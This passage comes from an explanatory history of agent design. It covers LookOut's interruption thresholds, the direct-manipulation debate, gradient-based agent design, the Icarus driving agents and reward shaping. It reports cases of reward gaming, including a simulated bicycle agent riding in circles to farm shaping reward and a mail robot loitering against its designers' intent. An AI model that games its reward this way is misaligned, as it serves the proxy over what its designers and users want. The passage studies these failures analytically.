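LookOut should therefore open the calendar if, for example, it is at least 58% sure she wants it, and leave her alone if it is only 50% sure. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If an unwanted appointment window were nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, the threshold would be 90%.

The threshold should change with the circumstances. When the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted window does more harm. If its utility falls from 0.2 to 0, the threshold rises to about 0.63. When she is in a hurry, having to open the calendar herself is more of a burden. If the utility of getting no help when she wants it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.5.

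Making the assistant less obtrusive also lowers the threshold. An unwanted window that fades away by itself might have a utility of 0.6, which brings the threshold down to 0.4, so an unobtrusive assistant can justifiably appear more often than an obtrusive one. By the same reasoning, a cartoon that the user has to dismiss before continuing should hardly ever appear. Several of the twelve design principles in Horvitz's paper, such as letting offers time out and making them easy to refuse, reduce *H* in this way.

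### Asking first

Asking adds a third row to the table. A question costs the user a little time if she wants the calendar, and disturbs her less than an unwanted window if she does not. Suppose its utility is 0.85 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The same formula, applied to each pair of neighbouring options, gives two thresholds:

- Asking beats doing nothing when *p* exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.45) ≈ 0.31.
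- Acting beats asking when *p* exceeds 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8.

LookOut should stay quiet below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. At the old threshold of 0.57, where acting and doing nothing are both worth about 0.66, asking is worth about 0.83.

The middle range, where asking is best, exists only if questions disturb the user little enough. If the utilities of asking fell to 0.65 and 0.55, perhaps because the user was giving a presentation, asking would never be the best option and the program would again have a single threshold of 0.57. The value of information is never negative, but it doesn't include the burden of obtaining the information, which here falls on the user.

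If the user does not answer, LookOut waits, then apologises and disappears. It waits longer when it estimates that she is more likely to want the service, or when the microphone picks up a "hmmm". Doing nothing is a safe default when the worst result is that she has to enter an appointment herself. A few years later, the office agents of the Electric Elves project faced decisions that could not be postponed.

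### Evidence and utilities

Horvitz's evidence for LookOut concerns timing. He recorded how long "several users" looked at a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. The delay was a matter of seconds and rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. He used this result to set how long LookOut waits before offering help. He doesn't report how often the classifier was right or compare people working with and without the assistant. The threshold can be calculated from the four utilities and the probability, so it needs no experiment. Showing that LookOut had good values for any of these inputs would require one, and Horvitz reports no such test.

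The utilities in LookOut were defaults. A user could replace them with her own, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand implies utilities. If the program can only act or do nothing, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 0.8 is implicitly treating an unwanted action as four times as bad as a wanted one is good. Setting a threshold is far easier than answering questions about lotteries over tons of tomatoes. It also gives the program less information, since she could choose the same number because interruptions annoy her or because she likes making appointments herself.

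Users who left the settings alone got the designer's estimate of how much they minded interruptions. Later work at Microsoft Research partly replaced that estimate with data from users. *BusyBody* describes a system that occasionally asked people how interruptible they were. The system used their answers, along with their computer activity, meetings, location and conversation, to model how much they would mind being interrupted. Other researchers tried to learn utilities from people's choices.

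LookOut did learn the probability, the other half of the calculation, from the individual user. It counted a message as relevant if she opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. This is a sensible stand-in for wanting the calendar, but the Wizard of Oz studies suggest that it can't distinguish a user who goes along with an offer she did not need from one who is glad of it.

### Control and predictability

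Some interface designers doubted that software should make these decisions. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated the question before two conference audiences. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended "direct manipulation", which he had named in 1982. In this style of interface, the user points at visible objects, sees the result within a tenth of a second and can reverse each step. Shneiderman regarded responsibility as the central issue. He wanted people to understand the display, feel in control and predict what the system would do, so that they would take responsibility for the outcome.

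Shneiderman also argued that a good display could make an agent unnecessary. His group had plotted 4,700 cases of young offenders on one screen, and unexpected lines appeared. The lines looked like a bug but were groups of people arrested for drug possession on the same day. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern, though people notice them at once.

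Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that direct manipulation suited older computers, where every file was where the user had put it. She said the web was vast, unstructured and constantly changing, and many of its new users could not program a video recorder. Busy people delegate to assistants and students, and she expected them to delegate to software that knew their habits and interests. According to Knouf, who summarised the debate for an MIT course, Maes did not intend her agents to look human or even to be visible, and their results would still need a direct-manipulation interface.

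Each of them was persuasive about a different kind of work. Someone exploring a database wants to look around, and an agent that did the looking for her would defeat the purpose. Copying a date from an email into a calendar is a chore that an agent can usefully take over. Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches. In LookOut, the agent fills in an ordinary appointment form that the user can edit or discard. Even when the date is wrong, the user is usually near the right page of the calendar. She can also call up LookOut by clicking an icon, or run it entirely by hand.

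In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997) accepted that agents were here to stay and asked what would make people comfortable with them. He wanted assurance that an agent would take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and that its user could always trace and undo what it had done. A threshold model can largely meet the first demand. For an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending a reply in the user's name, *H* might be fifty times *B* and the threshold about 0.98, so the agent would nearly always ask. Norman's rule is stricter, because it would require permission even at 0.99. It resembles the absolute prohibitions that Weld and Etzioni gave their planner and has the same advantage, that the user knows in advance what the agent will not do.

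His second demand is harder to meet than it looks. Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, points out that an undo command works well when the user has just done something herself and knows what she wants to reverse. When the software acted on its own, she may notice only a side effect some time later, and not know what caused it or where to change it. Erickson, then at Apple, describes an energy-saving system there that switched off the lights one Saturday evening. A six-year-old girl asked her father to make the computer do it again, and he could only tell her that it would do so in a few minutes.

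Erickson also separates an agent's ability to act on its own from its portrayal as a character, since each causes its own problems. In one project, high-school students used an encyclopedia with simple pictures of guides who recommended articles. One student felt angry and betrayed when a preacher led her to an article on the history of Illinois for no reason she could see. The pictures had led students to expect reasons that the software did not have. On this view, some of the hostility to the paper clip would have remained no matter how well Microsoft timed its appearances. LookOut could also appear as a talking character, but users could choose ordinary windows instead.

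A decision theorist can answer much of this by assigning negative utility to annoyance and loss of control, which raises the threshold for acting. Unpredictability is harder to handle because it is a property of the agent's behaviour over weeks, whereas LookOut's utilities cover one message at a time. Adjusting the threshold to the user's concentration, hurry and screen size improves each decision if the estimates are good. But LookOut may then open the calendar for one email on Monday and do nothing for a similar one on Tuesday, for reasons the user cannot see. Aplain rule such as "always ask first" does worse on some messages but is much easier to live with. To compare the two fairly, a designer would have to assign utilities to whole policies, including how well the user can anticipate them, and Horvitz's model has no way to represent that.

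## Schoppers and Shapiro, 1997: improving an agent by a measure it cannot perceive

LookOut weighed its options one email at a time. Another approach is to measure how well things go for the user, on average, over the whole time an agent runs, and to change the agent's program to raise that average. Schoppers and Shapiro presented a method for doing this at a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island, in July 1997. Their method does not require the agent to perceive the measure. NASA paid for part of the work.

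Marcel Schoppers had worked on robots that react to whatever happens. A classical planner produces a sequence of actions, which may become useless when something unexpected happens. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) used a planner to prepare reactions in advance, so that the robot could cope even with sabotage. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions, which makes it a policy in the sense used for Markov decision processes. Such plans can be very large. A robot with 30 on-off sensors can receive over a billion combinations of readings, and a plain table would need an entry for each. A complete plan is trivial to construct if it can be large or slow to use, but making it both compact and quick is difficult.

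Daniel Shapiro has a master's degree in AI from MIT and a doctorate in management science from Stanford, according to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*. He completed the doctorate four years after the workshop.

### The user's terms and the agent's sensors

A universal plan specifies what a robot does in every situation its sensors can distinguish, but the people around it may care about other distinctions. Schoppers and Shapiro give safety, opportunity and throughput as examples of what users want to judge the robot by. They regard the mismatch as a problem of user acceptance.

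The robot that carries post around an office might sense its position, its battery level and the time, but it has no sensor for whether it has startled somebody. The designer could ask the user to state her preferences in the robot's terms, but she would have to work out how wheel speed affects safety. Learning by trial and error would not solve the problem either. In reinforcement learning, which Schoppers and Shapiro cite, an agent improves its policy using a reward it receives at each step, so it can't learn this way from a measure it doesn't receive.

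Schoppers and Shapiro had the designer apply the measure. The robot still acts on what it senses, while the designer evaluates the results in the user's terms and uses the evaluation to decide which part of the program to change.

### From an average to a gradient

The abstract outlines a method that takes the user's objective as an average over time, calculates its gradient with respect to the state transitions that the agent influences, and uses the gradient to improve the design step by step. The mathematics here is reconstructed from that outline and from standard results about Markov chains, and the office robot is an added illustration, not one of Schoppers and Shapiro's examples.

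Once the designer has settled the robot's program, the robot and its surroundings form a *Markov chain*, which is a Markov decision process with no choices left in it. If every state can eventually lead to every other, the chain spends a definite share of its time in each one in the long run. The user's average utility is

*J* = Σ *s*(*i*) *u*(*i*),

where *s*(*i*) is the share of time in state *i* and *u*(*i*) is what that state is worth to her per step.

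Suppose the robot is either on schedule, which is worth 10 to the user on average, or behind schedule, which is worth 2. When it is on schedule it falls behind at the next step with probability *a* = 0.2, and when it is behind it catches up with probability *b* = 0.3. It is then on schedule for *b*/(*a* + *b*) = 60% of the time, and

*J* = (10*b* + 2*a*)/(*a* + *b*) = 6.8.

The derivative of the average is −8*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = −9.6 with respect to *a* and 8*a*/(*a* + *b*)² = +6.4 with respect to *b*. Cutting the chance of falling behind by one percentage point therefore raises the average by about 0.096, which is more than the increase of about 0.064 from raising the chance of catching up by one point.

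Both numbers follow from the advantage of being on schedule over being behind, which is 8 at the current step. One step later, a robot that started on schedule is still on schedule with probability 0.8, and one that started behind has caught up with probability 0.3, so the expected advantage is (0.8 − 0.3) × 8 = 4. It halves again at every step, so the total is 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16. A change to *a* matters only while the robot is on schedule, which is 60% of the time, giving 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. A change to *b* matters in the other 40%, giving 0.4 × 16 = 6.4.

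The same reasoning works for a chain of any size. Moving a small amount of probability δ from one transition out of state *i* to another changes the average by about

δ × *s*(*i*) × (the total advantage of the new destination over the old one).

So the designer should look for states that occur often and have exits that differ greatly in their consequences for the user.

The conclusion about prevention depends on measuring both changes in percentage points. Halving *a* to 0.1 and doubling *b* to 0.6 have the same effect, since each puts the robot on schedule 75% of the time and raises the average to 8. Whether prevention is the better choice depends on how much engineering time each improvement takes, which the gradient does not measure.

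### A state the robot cannot recognise

With only two states, comparing *a* and *b* gives the same ratio of 3 to 2 for any user who prefers the robot to be on schedule. With a third state, the user's preferences can change which improvement comes first.

Suppose the robot sometimes stops where it blocks a doorway, and its sensors cannot distinguish a doorway from any other stretch of corridor. From normal running it falls behind with probability 0.125 and blocks a doorway with probability 0.125. From either state it returns to normal with probability 0.5. The manager of the post room cares mostly about throughput, and someone with an office on the corridor cares mostly about getting out of it:

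| | Post-room manager | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of normal running | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of being behind schedule | 1 | 7 |
| Utility of blocking a doorway | 7 | 1 |
| Long-run average | 8 | 8 |
| Slope for the chance of falling behind | −9.3 | −1.3 |
| Slope for the chance of blocking a doorway | −1.3 | −9.3 |

The manager's and the office worker's measures give the robot the same average score, but they would lead the designer to work on different parts of the program. A change that made delays two percentage points less likely and blocked doorways one percentage point more likely would raise the manager's average by about 0.17 and lower the office worker's by about 0.07. The designer can calculate these effects even though the robot never detects a doorway.

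Because the robot cannot detect doorways, the designer needs another source, such as a human observer or a simulation, to estimate how often it blocks one and what makes it do so. These estimates are much harder to get for serious accidents, which are rare, than for common events. If an accident happens once in 10,000 steps, an observer who watches 100,000 steps will see about ten, too few to show reliably whether a small change to the program helped.

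### Design by the designer

The finished agent in this method follows its program and does no optimising, and the user's objective can stay in the designer's calculations. The agent does not need explicit beliefs, desires and intentions that it can reason about, unlike the mobile robot that Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) described in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*.

The calculation was already known. Evans (1978), in *Markov Chain Design Problems*, had used gradients to choose the speed of a server in a queue, which amounts to deciding which machine or computer to buy. Glynn (1986), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Stationary Probabilities of a Markov Chain*, surveyed ways of computing such gradients and added one based on random simulation. Schoppers and Shapiro cite neither. Their contribution was to apply such a gradient to an agent whose users judge it by things it cannot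 sense.

Evans distinguishes design problems, such as buying a machine with a fixed speed, from control problems, such as adjusting the speed whenever a queue builds up. A design decision can affect many states at once, so it resembles a control problem in which several states must share the same decision. Evans points out that dynamic programming, the standard method for finding the best action in each state, does not work under that restriction. The office robot faces the same restriction because it must behave identically in any two states that its sensors cannot distinguish. A gradient can handle this restriction. If a new speed setting affects both normal running and blocked doorways, the designer adds the two effects together.

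Leaving the optimisation to the designer has a safety advantage, since a person can check each change before the robot uses it. But the robot can't adapt on its own. If the office moves to another building or the robot gets a new user, the designer has to estimate the transitions or the utilities again. In his later work on Icarus, Shapiro gave the agent a reward and let it learn.

### How far to trust the gradient

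The slopes are accurate only near the present design. If the two-state robot always caught up at the next step, the slope of 6.4 would give a value of 6.8 + 0.7 × 6.4 = 11.28, which is impossible because no state is worth more than 10. The true value is about 8.67. A designer can limit this error by changing the design in small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one.

A search that proceeds by small steps can stop at a design that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant alternative. Evans could guarantee only a local optimum, and called it embarrassing that he could prove nothing stronger even for his simple queue. In a large number of cases, he checked the search's result against the values over the whole range of speeds, and the search had found the best one each time. But a queue with one adjustable speed is a very easy case. A robot's program has many parts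 that interact, and a faster route might be an improvement only after the designer has also changed how the robot passes people.

Irreversible accidents cause a different problem, and a serious one for a measure meant to capture safety. Suppose the robot can't recover once it has left the good state, so *b* = 0. For any *a* above zero, the robot eventually enters the bad state and stays there, and the long-run average is 2. The slope for *a* is then zero, so the gradient gives the designer no reason to make the accident less likely.

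Evans excludes such cases from his long-run version by assuming that, after some number of steps, the chain could be in any state, wherever it started. He also gives a discounted version, which avoids the difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the good state and can never recover has an expected total of about 49 when *a* is 0.2 and about 62 when *a* is 0.1. A designer who uses discounting has to decide how much less the user cares about next year than about today, but that seems worth doing if some accidents are permanent.

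### When the user's average changes

The two-state calculation treats the values 10 and 2 as fixed. They are averages over everything that the user cares about but the robot cannot sense, and a change to the program may alter them.

Suppose the user wants a quiet corridor as well as post delivered on time. When the robot is on schedule, a step is worth 12 to her if the corridor is quiet and 2 if it is noisy. At present the corridor is noisy in 20% of those steps, so their average value is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. The robot has no microphone, and the designer's model contains only the two states and their average values.

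The designer sees the slope of −9.6 and makes the robot drive faster while it is on schedule, which halves the chance of falling behind to 0.1. Under the model, the user's average should rise from 6.8 to 8. But the motor is louder at that speed, so the corridor is now noisy in 60% of the steps when the robot is on schedule. Being on schedule is therefore worth only 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. The new average is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, so the user is worse off than before, even though the robot is on schedule more often.

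Evans's formula for the gradient shows what went wrong. If a prime stands for the rate of change as the designer varies *a*, then

*J*′ = Σ *s*′(*i*) *u*(*i*) + Σ *s*(*i*) *u*′(*i*).

The first sum, which covers changes in how often each state occurs, is −9.6, as before. The second covers changes in what each state is worth. If the value of being on schedule falls in a straight line from 10 to 6 as *a* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it changes by 40 per unit of *a*, and the second sum is 0.6 × 40 = 24. The full slope is therefore +14.4, so the designer was changing *a* in the wrong direction.

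Evans could calculate the second sum because he had a formula for how the machine's speed affected its running costs, but the robot's designer has no formula for noise. In their abstract, Schoppers and Shapiro take the gradient with respect to the transitions, which corresponds to the first sum alone.

The method is iterative, so a designer who consults the user after each change would at least discover that the user's average had fallen. When a step fails, Evans's search tries a smaller one in the same direction, but that would fail here too, because even a cut from 0.2 to 0.19 lowers the average, to about 6.65.

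The designer can repair the model by splitting "on schedule" into a quiet state worth 12 and a noisy state worth 2. When the robot speeds up, those values stay fixed and the extra noise changes the transitions, which the gradient includes. The robot still needs no microphone, but the designer has to know that noise matters, and has to split the model again if speeding up also makes the robot spill coffee.

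The two-state calculation is reliable only if the robot's program affects the user only through how often each state in the model occurs. The abstract does not state this condition. Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe a related condition called structural alignment, under which an agent can affect human utility only through features that its own reward also depends on.

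## Icarus: driving agents programmed by reward

Schoppers and Shapiro left all the optimising to the designer. Shapiro moved part of it into the agent with Icarus, a programming language he presented in his 2001 Stanford dissertation, *Value-Driven Agents*. The designer supplies a reward function and a program that leaves some choices open, and the agent learns from experience how to make them. Shapiro tested Icarus on simulated freeway traffic, where a single program produced four noticeably different drivers depending on the reward function.

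### How an Icarus program chooses

An Icarus program has up to three parts. The *objective* is what the program should bring about, the *requirements* are conditions that must hold before it can act, and the *means* are alternative ways of reaching the objective. The interpreter checks the objective first and stops if it is already true. Otherwise, if the requirements hold, it picks one of the means. Each part can call other Icarus programs, down to single actions and sensor readings.

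The interpreter goes through the whole program again at every step. It can therefore respond to any change that the program recognises, as Schoppers's universal plans could. Shapiro and Gervasio print the top level of the driving program, which amounts to five rules in order of priority:

1. If a collision is imminent, brake hard.
2. If the car ahead in the same lane is slower, respond to it.
3. If the car is not at its target speed, speed up or slow down.
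4. If a faster car is coming up behind, respond to it.
5. Otherwise, keep the present lane and speed.

Rules 2 and 4 let the agent choose among several actions. Behind a slower car, it may move left, move right, slow down or continue as it is, but it may not speed up.

Icarus estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes each of these options now and keeps to its learned policy afterwards, then chooses the option with the highest estimate. Suppose a car doing 65 mph comes up behind one doing 55, and the estimates are 40 for moving left, 37 for moving right, 33 for carrying on and 31 for slowing down. The agent moves left because that option has the highest estimate. If the slower car had changed lanes first, rule 2 would no longer have applied, and the interpreter would have gone straight to rule 3.

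Each estimate is a linear function, or weighted sum, of the agent's observations, such as the time to impact. A weighted sum can't represent a preference for the middle of a measurement's range. For example, the target speed minus the actual speed should ideally be zero, but a linear function of that difference must rate either ever-faster or ever-slower driving as better. The driving program therefore also calculates the absolute value of the difference and passes it to the options for cruising and changing lanes. The agent learns the weights, but a programmer had to recognize that it would need this quantity.

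The value of an action also depends on why the agent is taking it. Slowing down has different consequences when the car in front is close than when it is far away, but a programmer writing a general routine for slowing down would not normally include the distance to another car as an input. Icarus automatically passes such measurements down to a routine from the routines that called it.

Shapiro and Gervasio base the design on what they call the separation hypothesis, that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives". "Legal" here means allowed by the program, not by traffic law. Chess programs already work this way, with fixed rules for which moves are possible and a numerical score for how good each one is. In Icarus, a fixed program called the *skill* determines which actions the agent may take in each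 situation. The design combines the two approaches that Weld and Etzioni had set against each other, since the skill prohibits some actions and the reward handles trade-offs among the rest.

### Learning with SHARSHA

An Icarus agent starts without good estimates and improves them as it drives. Its learning algorithm, SHARSHA, extends a standard one called SARSA, whose name stands for State, Action, Reward, State, Action. SARSA keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it compares that estimate with the reward *r* it has just received plus the discounted estimate for its next action *a*′ in the next state *s*′, and moves part of the way towards it:

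*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the estimate for accelerating was 20, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next action is 30 and γ is 0.9, the new evidence suggests 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 20 to 20.8. The algorithm doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because it samples them by acting.

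In Icarus, each action is at the bottom of a stack of routines. As part of driving, an agent might accelerate to reach its target speed and, at the next step, brake to avoid trouble. SHARSHA (State Hierarchy, Action, Reward, State Hierarchy, Action) updates the estimate for every routine in the stack it has just used. It bases all these updates on the estimate for the action at the bottom of the new stack, which uses the fullest information about the situation. Suppose the estimates were 24 for driving, 22 for reaching the target speed and 20 for accelerating, and the estimate for braking is 30. Each of the first three then moves a tenth of the way towards 28, to 24.4, 22.6 and 20.8. Icarus uses linear functions, so it makes these changes by adjusting their weights.

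Shapiro proved that SHARSHA's estimates converge under common Markov assumptions. These assumptions are doubtful for a car that senses only six of the several hundred other cars on the road, since a queue further ahead will affect the car before its sensors detect it. So the evidence that the algorithm works on the freeway is mainly experimental.

### One skill, four drivers

The simulated freeway was a three-lane loop without entrances or exits. An Icarus program controlled one car, and every other car followed a fixed table of reactions. The Icarus car could sense its target speed, the presence and relative speed of the six cars around it, the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and whether it was safe to change lanes. It had six actions: speed up by 2 mph, slow down by 2 mph, keep going, move one lane left, move one lane right, and brake in an emergency.

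Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, called the approach "programming by reward". The researchers gave the same driving skill to four agents and let each of them learn from a different reward function:

| Driver | Earns reward for | Loses reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | | Deviating from its target speed |
| Safe | Long times to impact with the cars ahead and behind | |
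| Goldfish | | Speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes |
| Reckless | Short times to impact with the cars ahead and behind | Deviating from its target speed |

The airport driver has a flight to catch, and the goldfish driver has an imaginary fishbowl as luggage. After learning, the four drivers behaved very differently. The safe driver kept the greatest distance from the car in front and strayed furthest from its target speed. Its reward did not include speed, so it slowed down whenever that lengthened the time to a possible collision.

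The goldfish driver was less predictable. It cut in front of faster cars less often than any of the others, as expected of an agent that avoids every manoeuvre. But it also followed the car in front most closely, at about the same distance as the airport driver. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute this to a "cruise control effect", in which a driver who resists changing speed gradually creeps up on slower traffic. In a real car this could harm the fish, because following closely makes the emergency rule more likely to take over, and a sudden stop would upset the bowl more than several gentle changes of speed. A designer trying to imagine a passenger's wishes might easily have written this reward and expected a gentle ride.

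The experiment supports the separation hypothesis in that one skill was enough to produce four recognisable styles. It is weaker evidence that programming by reward can give a user the style she wants, because the researchers invented both the drivers and their rewards, and no passenger judged the results. Driving remained the standard example as Icarus developed. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* uses highway driving to illustrate a version that calculates reward internally and repairs its own skills. In *A Unified Cognitive Architecture for Physical Agents*, Langley and Choi use city driving to illustrate a version modelled more closely on human psychology.

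### Twenty-four choices or twenty thousand

The skill also made learning much faster. In *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*, Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) compared two Icarus agents with the same reward. One used the structured driving program, and the other a "flat" program that allowed every feasible action in every situation, as reinforcement learning usually does.

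The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with a lower reward, because its program ruled out many policies. It learned about two orders of magnitude faster, and its reward was still higher after 250,000 steps. They later counted more than 20,000 state-action pairs in the flat program and 24 in the structured one. Spread evenly, 250,000 steps would give the structured agent over 10,000 tries at each pair and the flat agent about 12.

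Shapiro and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in asymptotic performance, the level an agent reaches once it has finished learning. That seems too strong, because the flat program permits everything the structured one does, so with accurate estimates it would eventually do at least as well. Shapiro and Gervasio later explain more carefully that the flat agent failed to find the better policy in any reasonable time. They also introduce the experiment as a comparison of SHARSHA with SARSA, but most of the gain came from the smaller program, in which a person had already worked out what the agent would otherwise have had to learn.

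Others were finding the same thing. In 2000, Andre and Russell presented a language for partly written agent programs in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Its features included interrupts, which let a robot break off what it is doing to clean its camera lens and then resume. They proved that the agent's learning converges to the best policy among those its program permits. They tested the language on a simulated robot that delivered mail, patrolled four locations for occasional extra rewards and had to keep its battery charged. The program reduced the number of values the robot had to learn from 307,200, one for each action in each of 38,400 states, to 15,800, and the robot learned far faster. These counts aren't comparable with Icarus's 24 pairs, because each of Andre and Russell's values is a single number, whereas Icarus attaches a formula over several measurements to each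 pair.

Andre and Russell's robot also did something its designers had not intended. They had written the program on the assumption that it should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver, but under the rewards they had chosen, the best behaviour was to loiter in the mail room until mail arrived, because being elsewhere delayed deliveries. The robot learned to loiter by using its navigation routine to stay put. When they tightened the program to prevent this, the robot patrolled and earned less reward.

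Whether the tighter program was an improvement depends on what the designers wanted. If they cared about the patrol for its own sake, the reward undervalued it and the tighter program made up for that, but if the reward was right, the program only made the robot worse. Andre and Russell suggest that the designer debug the agent by repeatedly watching what it learns and adjusting its program. This works for behaviour as visible as loitering, but the designer still has to decide whether the program or the reward is at fault.

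### What keeps the reckless driver from crashing

The reckless driver earns more reward the closer it comes to a collision, but it does not hit the car in front. The emergency rule comes first in the program and leaves no choice, so the agent brakes whatever its estimates are. Its reward affects its behaviour only where the skill allows alternatives. Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can therefore write reward functions without constraint.

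That freedom depends on how good the skill is. In the simulator, emergency braking instantly slows the car enough to avoid a collision with the one ahead, so the rule cannot fail. A real car that is closing on another at 10 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to match its speed, or about 12 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. With that delay, a rule that waited until the gap was 8 metres would cause a crash on the road, even though it works in the simulator.

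An error of this kind would also affect the four drivers differently. The safe driver stays well back, so it would seldom depend on the emergency rule. The reckless driver has an incentive to get as near to another car as the rule allows, so it would find any gap in the rule much sooner. Separating the skill from the reward makes each easier to write, but the reward still determines how close the agent comes to the skill's limits.

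A skill can also allow actions that harm people other than the passenger. This one let agents change lanes in front of a faster vehicle, and the researchers counted how often each agent did so. The manoeuvre may be safe for the agent because the other driver will brake, but none of the four rewards includes the inconvenience to that driver. Two of them discourage cutting in for other reasons, since the goldfish driver avoids all manoeuvres and the safe driver gets less reward when a faster car is close behind. The airport driver's reward doesn't discourage it, and the reckless driver's encourages it.

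Icarus can impose an absolute prohibition, which a penalty in the reward cannot do, however large it is. But the prohibition works only in situations that someone has foreseen and that the sensors can recognise.

### Rewards that pay for going in circles

By the time Shapiro wrote his dissertation, other researchers had seen simple reward functions go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a version of SARSA to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it learns that reaching the goal earns a reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

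In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding its bicycle towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the bicycle as circling near the goal, but the agent was rewarded for its direction and could earn the reward anywhere.

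Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the road has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 100 − 3 = 97. Riding forward one position and back again lowers the total by 2, so there is no reason to do it.

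Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves along the road. A forward move then earns 3 − 1 = 2, and a backward move still earns −1. The direct ride earns 6 + 100 = 106, and each extra move back and forth adds 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before heading for the goal, so it never has a reason to arrive.

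The remedy is to penalize going back. The designer gives each position a number, called its *potential*: 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, and 9 at the goal. The bonus for a move is the rise in potential, which is negative when the agent goes backwards. A forward move still gains 2, but a backward move now loses 1 + 3 = 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. The direct ride scores 106, as it would under the faulty bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal collects the same 9 points in total bonus, so any detour loses as much as it did originally.

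Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. If Φ(*s*) is the potential of state *s*, the designer may add

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for any move from *s* to *s*′ without changing which policies are best. Over three moves, starting from *s*₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

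The terms for the states in between cancel. In tasks that continue indefinitely, discounting shrinks the term for the latest state towards zero, and in tasks that end, the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, every policy's total changes by −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards may make a worse policy the best one, except for the rescaling that utility theory already allows. On Klassen's road, a plain forward bonus of less than 2 would have been harmless, because a round trip would still have lost reward. But the designer can only establish this by working out the net reward of every loop, which is easy with four positions and very hard for a bicycle in a field.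 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

Keeping the best policy the same does not ensure that the agent will find it quickly or behave safely while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in a small grid world to reach a goal beyond a line of lava, where stepping into the lava ended the attempt. With a plain bonus for getting closer to the goal, no agent learned the task in 20 runs. A potential based on the shortest open route sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance did not clearly speed up learning, and it more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

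Those deaths follow from the theorem's requirement that the potential be zero wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava. The straight-line potential is −1 at the start and rises towards the goal, so halfway along the path a step into the lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has just started learning does not know that. These early deaths waste some time in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal for a car learning on a real road.

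### A reward that is wrong from the start

Shaping and Icarus both use a designer's knowledge to speed up learning. Shaping adds that knowledge to the reward, where a careless bonus can change what the agent is trying to do, while Icarus builds it into the skill and leaves the reward unchanged. A restriction on the agent's behavior can rule out a good policy, as Andre and Russell's ban on loitering did when judged by their reward, but it can't create a new incentive to go in circles.

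Neither method corrects a wrong reward. Suppose a passenger wants to reach the airport on time without a crash, and the designer gives her the safe driver. A well-chosen potential could help the agent learn sooner to keep its distance, but it would still stray further from its target speed than the other drivers. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy gets her to the airport too late for her flight.

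The designer could combine the two rewards, but would then have to decide how many seconds of time to impact to trade for each extra mile per hour. That trade-off belongs to the passenger, and it can't be derived from the traffic, either by SHARSHA or with a potential. Researchers who write rewards for cars by hand still make this kind of mistake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that driving itself is difficult, with objectives that partly conflict and differ in priority.

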